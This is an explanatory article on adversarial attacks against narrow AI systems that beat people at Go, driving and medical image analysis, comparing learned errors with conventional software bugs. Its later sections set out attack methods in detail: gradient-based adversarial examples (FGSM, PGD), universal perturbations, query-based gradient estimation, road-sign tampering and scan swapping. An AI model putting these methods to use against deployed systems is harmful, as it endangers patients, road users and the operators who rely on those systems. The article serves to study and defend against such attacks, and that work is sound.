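# Security risks of AI systems that outperform humans at games, driving and scientific image analysis

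## What are these systems, and in what sense do they outperform people?

A narrow AI system is a computer program that has learned one task from examples, such as playing Go, driving a car or finding tumours in medical images. Some of these programs now do their task better than people do on average, and a few do it better than any living person. Once people rely on such a program, others have a reason to attack it, whether to cheat at a game, stop or misdirect a car, or cause a scan to be misread. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them, and much of its evidence on highly capable systems comes from Go, driving and image analysis.

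KataGo is a free program that plays Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones on a grid and compete to surround territory. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *PRET is a few-shot system for pan-cancer recognition without example training* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) presents PRET, which sorts slides of human tissue into categories such as cancerous and healthy. PRET is a research system, while KataGo and Waymo's cars are in everyday use.

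### How they work

All three kinds of system are built around neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns one set of numbers into another, such as the pixels of an image into a probability of cancer. The calculation passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing any negative total with zero. A large network has many millions of weights, and programmers don't choose their values by hand.

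Training sets them. In the simplest case the developers collect examples, each a pair of an input *x* and its right answer *y*, and measure how wrong the network's output is on each pair. The training program works out how that error would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the step a great many times. What it pushes down is an average:

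$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *f* is the network, *w* its weights, *n* the number of examples and *L* the measure of error. Deployment means using the finished network on new inputs, usually with the weights frozen until the developers release another version.

KataGo learns mostly from games against itself. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, the American computer scientist David Wu developed the program by refining the self-play method of AlphaZero, an earlier family of game programs. KataGo's network estimates who is winning and by how many points. Before each move, the program searches possible continuations and uses these estimates to evaluate the positions they lead to. The number of positions it examines is called its number of visits.

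A Waymo car carries cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and its software uses their signals to steer and brake. PRET cuts a slide into small tiles and converts each tile into a list of numbers, using a network that other researchers had already trained on tissue images. It compares those numbers with those from a handful of slides that pathologists have labelled, and combines the results into a prediction for the whole slide.

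### Go

The claim is simplest for Go, because a game has a winner. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, both without a handicap. When Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, met the Go program KataGo in Seoul in July 2026, he had a two-stone handicap, meaning two black stones were on the board before KataGo's first move. Korea JoongAng Daily valued this head start at roughly 18 points. Shin chose the handicap himself because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (quoted in Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*), and he thought he would be the favourite with three stones.

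Shin won the series 2–1. He resigned the first game after 245 moves, when the computer estimate put him 28.8 points behind, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. The Korea Times reported that, before the match, many experts would have considered one win a success, and some analysts had suggested that even six stones might be necessary. So in this setting, the gap between the best human and this program was smaller than many Go professionals had assumed.

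There is still a gap between KataGo and Shin. If the head start was worth about 18.5 points, KataGo made up about 47 points in the first game, 14 in the second and 7 in the third, which suggests Shin would have lost all three without his extra stones. This estimate is crude because a player who starts ahead plays to stay ahead, and Shin had said he would avoid fights for that reason. In an even game, both sides would have played differently. Three games are also very few, and Shin said he was not confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

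The conditions favoured him too. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026) reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* that Shin had five hours of thinking time for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Korea JoongAng Daily gave KataGo's reported capacity as 26,000 variations in those 20 seconds, so even with these restrictions it searched far more than any person can.

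Shin won by playing well and did not look for a defect in KataGo. In the second game he steered into a memorised opening sequence of more than 50 moves that settled about a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to complicate the position. The program does have a defect, and players far weaker than Shin have used it to win games without a handicap. Against opponents who try to play well rather than exploit that defect, KataGo is stronger than the best human.

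### Driving

The case that driverless cars outperform people depends on comparing their crash rates with those of human drivers. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. That is 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 that the company gives for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, its rate was 95% lower. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

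Most of the work in this comparison goes into estimating the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo starts from police records of crashes in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It then adjusts the rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others. Finally, it raises the rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that last correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink to about 74%, which would not change the conclusion.

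Waymo's assessment of its own cars invites doubt, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, did a second analysis using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report scrapes that no ordinary driver would, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written account of each reported crash and counted only those that a reasonable person would have called the police about. They found 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives an 81% reduction for injury crashes, close to Waymo's figure.

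The agreement between the two analyses is reassuring but incomplete. The institute had to use Waymo's own mileage figures because no American rule requires companies to publish them. It found that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Neither analysis fully adjusts for the time of day. Auto.cz notes in *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* that it hardly ever snows in these cities, a limit Waymo acknowledges.

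The human crash rate includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted, as the institute's president, David Harkey, noted when it published the results. Neither analysis compares the cars with careful, sober drivers, who would be harder to outperform. Both analyses support the claim that Waymo cars, on the city streets where they operate, are involved in far fewer crashes per mile than the ordinary mix of drivers. Waymo cars still have accidents, including one in which a car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

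### Medical images

The usual measure of performance on images is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). For a system that detects a disease, the AUC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1.

Li and colleagues report that PRET, after being shown only eight example slides, reached an AUC of 0.987 on CAMELYON16, a public collection of lymph-node slides in which the task is to find breast cancer that has spread. The average for 11 pathologists was 0.810, but they were working under a time limit in a 2016 competition. *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery* reports that human reading without the time limit reached 0.966, about level with the average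 of the five best algorithms in that competition. PRET's lead is about 0.18 over the time-limited score and 0.02 over the untimed one. Which comparison is fairer depends on how much time pathologists have in practice.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to score against. *Finding Holes*, a study of a program that detects a sieve-like growth pattern in prostate cancer, measured how well the program and nine pathologists each agreed with the pathologists on 88 slides. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects agreement for chance, averaged 0.66 for the program and between 0.35 and 0.62 for the individual pathologists. The program therefore agreed with the pathologists more closely than any one of them did, but this doesn't show that it was right more often.

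*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems. The researchers fixed their protocol and statistical plan in advance. They developed the AI system on CT scans of 2,310 patients and tested it on scans of 1,130 others, from five hospitals in the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway. They established each patient's true diagnosis from tissue analysis and at least three years of follow-up. The system combined the three best entries from an open contest with more than 430 developers, according to Karolinska Institutet's *AI can detect pancreatic cancer better than radiologists* (2025).

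Sixty-eight radiologists from 12 countries, with a median of nine years' experience, then read the scans of 391 of the test patients, of whom 144 had cancer. The AI system scored 0.92 and the radiologists averaged 0.88. Given one patient with cancer and one without, the AI ranked the patient with cancer lower about 8% of the time, and the radiologists about 12%. The researchers had planned to test whether the system was no more than 0.05 worse than the radiologists, and only then whether it was better. It passed both tests (p=0.001 for the second).

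That is good evidence for a modest advantage over the average radiologist on archived scans, but it doesn't show how the system would perform in a clinic, where far fewer than 37% of the people scanned have pancreatic cancer. Dawid Rutkowski, one of the researchers, told Karolinska Institutet that trials in clinical practice were the next step.

Randomised trials of AI in medical imaging tend to test doctors and software together. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports the largest recent one, which covered 105,934 women. Breast screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the standard method, in which two readers examine each mammogram, and the rate of false alarms was the same. The trial shows that AI helps radiologists, but not how the software would perform without them.

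### Averages, attackers and access

Security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. One threat model might describe a prankster who wants to stop a robotaxi, knows nothing about its software and can put objects in the road. Another might describe a hospital employee who wants a particular scan classified as cancerous and can edit the file before the classifier receives it. Only the second attacker could use an attack that requires editing the file.

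What the attacker knows depends largely on access to the model:

- White-box access means having the weights, so that the attacker can calculate exactly how the output responds to any change in the input.
- Grey-box access means being able to run the model on chosen inputs and see its internal predictions, for instance the probability that a Go network assigns to each possible move.
- Black-box access means seeing only the final behaviour: the move on the board, the car braking.

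Anyone who downloads KataGo has the first kind. A pedestrian watching a Waymo car has the third.

The attacker's interest also changes what counts as good performance. Average-case performance is how well a system does on typical inputs, and everything in the human comparisons above is of that kind. Worst-case performance is how well it does on inputs chosen to defeat it. With *D* for the inputs that ordinary use supplies and *S* for the inputs that the attacker is able to produce, the two errors are:

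$$\text{average case: } \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f_w(x),y)\big] \qquad \text{worst case: } \max_{(x,y)\in S} L(f_w(x),y)$$

Training lowers a system's average error but does not guarantee a low worst-case error. A classifier that errs on one input in a million has a very low average error, but an attacker who finds that input and can reproduce it makes the classifier fail every time.

Even average performance holds only for inputs like those in the test. PRET's AUC on lymph-node slides fell from 0.987 to 0.894 in a test across different hospitals, although nobody was trying to mislead it. KataGo's reputation comes from games against opponents who were trying to play well, Waymo's crash rate from traffic where hardly anyone was trying to fool the car, and the pancreatic cancer system's 0.92 from scans taken in routine care. An attacker can instead choose the position, the road scene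 or the scan.

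## How does their attack surface differ from that of conventional software?

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an adversary can influence it or extract something from it. Go programs, driverless cars and image classifiers run on ordinary computers, so they share the large attack surface of conventional software, whose rules programmers write line by line. Their neural networks add another kind of weakness, because what a network has learned can produce wrong answers even when all the code works as intended. Security teams have decades of practice in repairing coding errors, but much of it applies poorly to errors in what a network has learned.

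### A coding error and a learned error

The classic coding error is the buffer overflow. A programmer reserves memory for, say, 256 characters and copies in whatever arrives without checking its length. If someone sends 300 characters, the extra 44 overwrite whatever is next in memory. If the program uses that data to decide which instruction to run next, a carefully written message can give the sender control of the computer. Machine-learning software has memory-safety bugs like this too. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) mention one in TensorFlow, a widely used library for building neural networks, in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*.

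*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives an example of a learned error. Lohn ran a photograph of Healy Hall, a towered building on the Georgetown campus, through a common image classifier. The classifier labelled it "castle" with 85.8% confidence, a fair guess for a system with no category for universities. Lohn's attack program then made many small changes to the pixels that a person would struggle to notice, and the classifier labelled the altered image "triceratops" with 99.9% confidence. An input deliberately constructed to make a trained model err in this way is called an adversarial example. This one took no more than 20 lines of code and about a second of computing, though Lohn had white-box access through an exact copy of the network.

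The overflow is in the line that copies the text, and a reviewer who reads that line can see that the length check is missing. The triceratops answer comes from the combined effect of millions of weights, most of which also contribute to the classifier's correct answers, so nobody can find the mistake by reading through the weights. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the American standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights as they often can open-source code.

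The two errors are also found in different ways. A tester can find an overflow without knowing what the program is for, because the rule "never write past the end of the reserved space" applies to every program. Testing tools therefore feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and record each crash. The rule against overflows is part of the program's specification, which states what the program must and must not do on any input.

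Nobody can write such a specification for a tumour detector. It would have to read "answer *cancer* when the tissue contains cancer", and developers use training because they can't turn that sentence into a rule about pixels. Training can give them a low average error on labelled examples, but that doesn't guarantee correct answers on untested images. Lohn's altered photograph caused no crash and broke no rule in the code, so recognising the error required knowing that the picture showed a building.

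Go comes closer to having a specification, because the rules determine who has won, and a superhuman program that loses to a weak player has clearly made a mistake. But no one can calculate the best move in most positions, so a mid-game mistake may go unnoticed if the opponent doesn't exploit it. A misread scan can go unnoticed for far longer, as the years of follow-up in the pancreatic cancer study suggest.

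### Valid inputs and who can send them

An overflow attack relies on input that the program should have rejected, and the programmer can fix the flaw by adding the missing check. Attacks on AI systems can use valid inputs. Lohn's photograph is a well-formed file of the right size, with every pixel value in the permitted range, and a legal Go move or a real sticker on a real road is also valid. To reject such inputs, a filter would have to detect that the network is about to misjudge them. Vassilev and colleagues cite Florian Tramèr's result that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them correctly despite the attack, which is the problem the filter was meant to avoid.

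An attacker can trigger a learned error by putting something in front of the system, without knowing how to break into a computer. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard policy report, emphasizes that ordinary physical objects become tools of attack. Part of the attack surface is therefore on someone else's property. In interface's *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing from a German think tank, Sven Herpig notes that it might be impossible to prove who put patches on a street to misdirect passing cars. A break-in over a network tends to leave records on machines that the defender owns.

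### Repairing the error and checking the repair

Programmers repair a buffer overflow by adding the missing length check and releasing a new version, and the rest of the program behaves as before. Spring and colleagues use "fix" only for changes like this that remove the vulnerable code, or for retiring the system. They call a measure that only makes the flaw harder to exploit, or limits the damage, a mitigation.

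To correct a learned error, developers have to retrain the network, because there is no faulty code to remove. They usually include adversarial examples with their correct labels in the training data, a method known as adversarial training. Retraining can change every weight, so it may fix the triceratops error but introduce errors on inputs the network used to classify correctly. Vassilev and colleagues report that adversarial training is expensive and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Lohn adds that retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack, and compares learned errors to hardware flaws, which are hard to correct after sale. Developers can also reduce the danger by putting rules around the network, such as requiring the car to slow down at every junction on its map, though the network will still misread the sign.

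Checking a repair is harder still. If a programmer changes the code to refuse everything longer than 256 characters, they can tell from the code that it will work without trying every long message. After retraining, developers can confirm that the network again labels the altered photograph of Healy Hall a castle, but they learn little about the altered photographs they haven't tried. Vassilev and colleagues describe how Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and how Tramèr and others defeated 13 published defences using adaptive attacks, which are designed or retrained with the defence in place. Researchers can sometimes prove that no change below a certain size will alter a network's answer to a particular picture, but these proofs don't cover every picture, and exact methods require a great deal of computation for large networks.

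### Why separately trained models share errors

Independently trained networks often share errors, even though their weights differ, whereas two teams that write the same program independently seldom introduce the same bug. Networks trained for the same task on similar data tend to divide the possible inputs in similar ways, with the border between "castle" and "not castle" in much the same place. An input altered to cross that border in one network is therefore likely to be on the wrong side in another. When an attack built against one model also works on another, this is called transfer.

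Lohn judged that the doctored photograph had a good chance of fooling other classifiers even if the attacker knew nothing more about them, although making them all label it "triceratops" would be harder. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore protects it less than it might seem to, because an attacker can train or download a substitute and practise on that. The problem is worse when many machines run the same network, as cars in a fleet may, because an object that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next one that passes it.

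### What an attacker can touch at each stage

A trained system passes through more stages than a conventional program, and each stage adds to the attack surface. For example, data poisoning corrupts the data that a model learns from, and it has no counterpart in conventional software, which has no training data. The table covers the stages from data to human supervision for a Go program, a driverless car and an image classifier.

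| Stage | Go program | Driverless car | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Mostly games the program plays against itself, so an attacker would have to tamper with the computers that generate them | Recordings of public roads, where anyone can place an object or stage a scene | Images and labels from hospitals, laboratories or public collections |
| Training | The developers' code and computers, and libraries by other people | The same, inside one company | The same, plus any ready-made network that the developers build on |
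| Weights | Open to everyone in KataGo's case; changing an opponent's copy requires access to the opponent's computer | In the cars and on company servers, out of reach without a theft or break-in | Public for many research models; on a vendor's or hospital's machines for products |
| Sensors and inputs | The attacker's own moves | Signs, lane markings, objects, light and radio signals | The specimen or patient, the scanner, and the image file on its way to the classifier |
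| Outputs | The move, and the program's estimates for anyone who runs a copy | Steering and braking, in view of bystanders | A score or label, and the report that carries it to a doctor |
| Human overseer | Often nobody during a game | Remote staff or a safety driver, where there is one | A radiologist, pathologist or scientist, who may overrule the answer or trust it |

How exposed each stage is depends on the system's design. KataGo's reliance on self-play removes most opportunities to corrupt its data, whereas a car company has to record public streets. PRET uses eight example slides, so an attacker who replaced one would alter an eighth of its reference material. PRET's attack surface also includes the work of the researchers who trained its underlying network.

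Attackers can learn from a model's outputs. Lohn reports that observing a model's inputs and outputs a few hundred or a few thousand times can be enough to work out how it operates, which helps attackers prepare the next step. In medicine, the outputs can also leak private information. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, so an unusually confident answer may reveal that a particular patient's record was in the training set, and therefore that the patient had the disease under study. An overflow can also expose private data, but this leak occurs through normal use of the model.

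The people who oversee an AI system can catch its errors, but they are also part of its attack surface. A radiologist who sees a healthy lung and a report of advanced cancer can reject the report. The Belfer Center describes an attacker who causes a stream of false alarms so that staff lose faith in the system and switch it off. He can then do what the system would have caught, even if the staff never believed a single wrong answer.

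### Legal moves, open roads and image files

The three systems differ most in their inputs. In Go, the software that runs the game refuses illegal moves, and a player on a full-sized board chooses among at most 361 points or a pass. An attacker cannot slightly alter a stone. He also places only half the stones, so he has to steer the program over many moves into a position it misjudges, while it replies to each one. But he has exact control over his input, because a stone on a given point means the same thing every time. Although each move offers few options, there are so many possible positions that the developers can test only a tiny part of them.

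Spring and colleagues argue that vulnerabilities arise where a system meets its surroundings. They point out that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before the aeroplane was invented. In the same way, stickers on a stop sign became a security problem for machine learning only when cars began to read signs. Anything can appear on a road, so an attacker has endless options, but has poor control over what the car receives because distance, angle and light keep changing.

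The image classifier is only one component of a car, so an attacker who fools it may not make the car fail. The Belfer Center's report opens with a terrorist who paralyses cities by putting $1.50 worth of tape on stop signs. Lohn notes that a car that misreads such a sign may still stop because its radar or laser sensor detects crossing traffic, because other cars are stopping, or because its instructions forbid crossing a blind junction at speed. The Belfer scenario requires all of these safeguards to fail at many junctions, so a misread sign in a laboratory test is weak evidence that a car would fail to stop on the road.

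An attacker who can write to an image file can set every pixel to an exact value, as Lohn did. Spring and colleagues question an assumption in much of the research about what such an attacker can do. Academic threat models often allow only a small change, limited by a perturbation budget, written ε. Computer permissions seldom impose such a limit, because someone who can write to a file can usually change all of it. A hospital intruder with write access could swap one patient's scan for another's without calculating a perturbation.

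Small changes to an image make sense when a person will also look at it and would notice if it were replaced. They also make sense when the attacker is a legitimate supplier of the image, such as a clinic that sends scans to an insurer, and wants the file to pass a later inspection. In a laboratory where software sorts thousands of images that nobody views, an attacker gains little by keeping the changes small.

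### How security bodies have classified the problem

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of software flaws and coordinates the response, usually publishes warnings about particular products. On 19 March 2020 it published one about a method: any classifier that developers train by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that almost all neural networks rely on. CERT/CC called the flaw "a vulnerability in the algorithm". With *f* now standing for the label that the network gives, the note's formal definition comes to this: for an input *x* with label *y*, an attacker can find another input *x′* such that

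$$\lVert x'-x\rVert<\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f_w(x')=y'\neq y$$

where the attacker chooses the wrong label *y′*. CERT/CC describes ε as arbitrary, which is too strong if it means "as small as one likes". A network's scores change gradually with its input, so a tiny enough change to a clearly classified picture leaves the label alone. The practical finding is that attackers have repeatedly succeeded with changes small enough for people to overlook. The effort ranged from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers, by CERT/CC's account.

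The rest of the note fits the standard form poorly. CERT/CC listed no vendors, because the warning describes no particular product, and left the severity score fields blank, which produces a score of 0. It knew of no specific practical solution. It advised using adversarial training, which makes attacks harder but does not rule them out, and surrounding the model with other protections, as with any software.

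Later that year, two of the note's writers, Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder, asked with colleagues what would happen if flaws in machine learning received numbers in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). This catalogue numbers most publicly known software flaws and held about 140,000 entries by August 2020. They found nothing in its rules to prevent such entries. However, American federal agencies must patch the vulnerabilities in a government database that admits only numbered flaws, so an entry for gradient descent would oblige them to install a patch that does not exist. MD5, a method for computing digital fingerprints of files, is a partial precedent. It received a number after researchers found ways to forge the fingerprints, but engineers could replace it with a stronger method, and they have no comparable replacement for gradient descent.

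The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, from March 2025, classifies attacks on predictive systems by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's aim, and what the attacker knows and can control. The aim may be to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong answers, or extract private information. The taxonomy leaves attacks on the underlying computers to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. This makes the scheme simpler, but a hospital that used it alone would overlook an intruder who replaces files.

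MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the CVE catalogue, has separate databases for attacks on conventional networks and on AI systems. The older one, ATT&CK, lists the ways intruders operate inside computer networks, and ATLAS lists the steps of attacks on AI systems in the same format. TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020) described an early version of ATLAS, released that year, as a combination of known hacking techniques and others unique to machine learning. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, the May 2026 release has 16 tactics, or intermediate goals of an attacker, and two of them are specific to AI: getting access to the model, and preparing the attack offline, for instance by training a substitute model.

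ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in autumn 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025) to roughly 101 by May 2026. Much of the new material concerns chatbots and AI agents (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026), so the higher count is not evidence that attacks on Go programs or cars have multiplied. The database now also grades each technique by the evidence behind it. A grade of "feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting, which is useful to know before paying for a defence.

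### How much of this is new?

The weakness of AI systems to crafted input is arguably not new, since conventional software has always failed on such input, as in an overflow. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for the American cybersecurity agency CISA, Lai and Spring argue that AI is a type of software. They describe adversarial inputs as conceptually similar to familiar failures to check input, and note that intruders have long disguised their traffic to evade detection systems. MITRE's *Odyssey* (2021) places the consequences of attacks on machine learning in the same few categories as those of attacks on other software.

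The security writer Bruce Schneier goes further and doubts that attackers will bother with the model. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier (2020) argues that someone who hacks into the system can swap the labels for "stop" and "45 mi/h", and so has no need to paint a stop sign. He compares this to encryption, where attackers rarely break the mathematics because the software around it is so much weaker. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) draw on their work at Sandia National Laboratories and similarly judge that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. Software bugs and model weaknesses can also combine. *Summoning Demons*, a study of exploitable bugs in machine-learning programs, explains that a memory error can let an attacker corrupt all the data a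 model works on, whereas an adversarial example affects only the attacker's own input.

The sceptics are right about consequences, and they are right that an intruder who already controls the computer has easier options than fooling the network. The comparison with encryption is less convincing. Encryption drives attackers elsewhere because its mathematics is strong, whereas Schneier himself calls machine learning a "sloppy misunderstood mess". He also concedes that fooling a model is safer for the attacker than hacking the computer it runs on, because the attacker uses the system as intended, and that it may scale better. Lai and Spring likewise call adversarial inputs "practically different" from ordinary failures to check input. The difference is that a programmer can state the check that stops the overflow, but nobody knows how to state one that stops the triceratops.

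Vassilev and colleagues describe a study that gives some evidence of what real attackers do. It examined a commercial system that detects fraudulent web pages partly by their appearance. Among 4,600 pages that the system had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. Fraudsters had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the academic literature. Criminals therefore do exploit learned errors outside the laboratory, using crude methods that cost almost nothing.

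The sceptics' argument is strongest for a hospital's image classifier, where an intruder who can alter the scan can probably alter the report as well. It is weaker for a car, because a person at the roadside can change what the car's sensors receive without any connection to its computers. In Go, a player with no access to the opponent's machine can influence the program only through moves, and has to find a legal sequence that the program misjudges.

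## How does an attacker find an input that makes a trained model fail?

An attacker who has a model's weights can use much the same calculation that trained it. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the error. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the error. If δ is the change to an input *x* whose right answer is *y*, the attacker tries to solve

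$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The condition under "max" means that no single pixel may change by more than the perturbation budget ε. If the model gets *x* right and *x* + δ wrong, the attacker has an adversarial example. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer instead minimises the error measured against that answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that most earlier attacks were different ways of approximately solving this problem.

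### Why tiny changes add up

An imaginary classifier looks for tumours in a greyscale image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and reports a tumour if the score is above zero. Some weights are 0.02 and the rest are −0.02. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.01, a hundredth of the range from black to white.

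One such change moves the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. But an attacker who knows the weights can brighten every pixel with a positive weight and darken every pixel with a negative one, so that all the changes push the score upwards:

$$0.01 \times 0.02 \times 10{,}000 = 2.0$$

That could raise the score from −1 to +1. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic formula, its estimated chance of a tumour rises from 27% to 73%.

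Now suppose that someone changes every pixel by the same amount but tosses a coin for each one to decide whether to make it brighter or darker. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical net change grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Here it is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, which moves the estimate of 27% by less than half a percentage point. The aligned change has a hundred times as much effect on the score as the random one, and this ratio grows with the size of the image.

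*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a linear model's score. If an image has *n* pixels and the model's weights have average size *m*, changing each pixel by at most ε can shift the score by ε*mn*, which grows with *n*. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that random noise has to be about √*n* times as large as the smallest adversarial change to alter a linear classifier's answer. The paper extends this result to networks whose borders between classes don't curve too sharply, and the extended result closely matched measurements on the best image classifiers of the time.

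A classifier can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail on a change too faint to see. Training on random noise also does little to protect a network from attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on noisy images of handwritten digits, and the networks still misread 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, about as many as a network trained without noise.

An attacker doesn't need full control of the image. Fawzi and colleagues calculated that an attacker limited to a random 1% of the possible directions of change needs a change only about ten times larger than the smallest one that works with full control. A change of that size may still be hard to see.

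### Following the gradient

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, because the signal passes through many layers. The attacker uses the gradient instead, a list of how fast the error would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. The software that trains networks can calculate it in a single backward pass. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the whole budget in whichever direction raises the error:

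$$\delta=\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_w(x),y)\big)$$

When FGSM changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range (ε = 0.25), one network's error rate on handwritten digits rose from about 1% to 89.4%, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits. With ε = 0.007, FGSM changed the label that GoogLeNet, a much larger classifier, gave one photograph.

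FGSM finds the best possible change only if the model is linear. In a network the gradient shifts as the image changes, so a direction that raises the error at first may stop doing so partway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_w(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size. The projection Π resets any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value. The attack usually starts from a random point within this limit, and the attacker can rerun it from other starting points.

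Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to PGD. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that correctly labelled 94.1% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories. Accuracy fell to 3.7% when each colour value could change by up to 3 of its 255 steps, and to 0.7% when it could change by up to 8.

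PGD's extra steps matter most against a network trained to resist attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained one on adversarial examples, and it labelled 87.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when not under attack. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. Testing it with FGSM alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

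A better attack might push the figure lower still, because accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on the accuracy the network would keep against the best possible attack. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the runs ended with very similar errors. They conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that no stronger attack exists.

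### One change for many images

FGSM and PGD calculate a new change for every image, which is impractical for someone who wants to mislead a camera as it runs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single fixed pattern *v* can make a classifier change its answer on most natural photographs. The attacker looks for a small *v* such that

$$P_x\big(f_w(x+v)\neq f_w(x)\big)\ \ge\ r$$

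where *f* stands for the label, the probability is over ordinary images, and *r* is the share of them that the attacker wants to affect. The method works through a collection of images. Whenever the current pattern fails on one, it adds the small extra change that pushes that image over the border of its class, then trims the pattern back to the budget.

The linear example shows why a universal pattern is possible. The best change there depends only on the signs of the weights, so it is the same for every image. Real networks are less uniform, and a universal pattern has to be stronger than one made for a single image. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, notes that the usual distortion of about 4% is often slightly visible. But the attacker can do all the calculation in advance, as *CD-UAP* (2020) points out. That paper also develops patterns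 aimed at chosen classes of image, which would presumably attract less attention than a pattern that affects every class.

### Attacking without the weights

An attacker who can't see the weights can sometimes measure the gradient by querying the model. Suppose the imaginary tumour classifier returns its score. Brightening one pixel by 0.01 moves the score up or down by 0.0002, and the direction gives the sign of that pixel's weight. With 10,001 queries, one for each pixel and one for the unaltered image, the attacker learns the sign of every weight, which is all the information about the model that FGSM uses. Practical query attacks use fewer queries by changing many pixels at once and estimating the gradient from the results.

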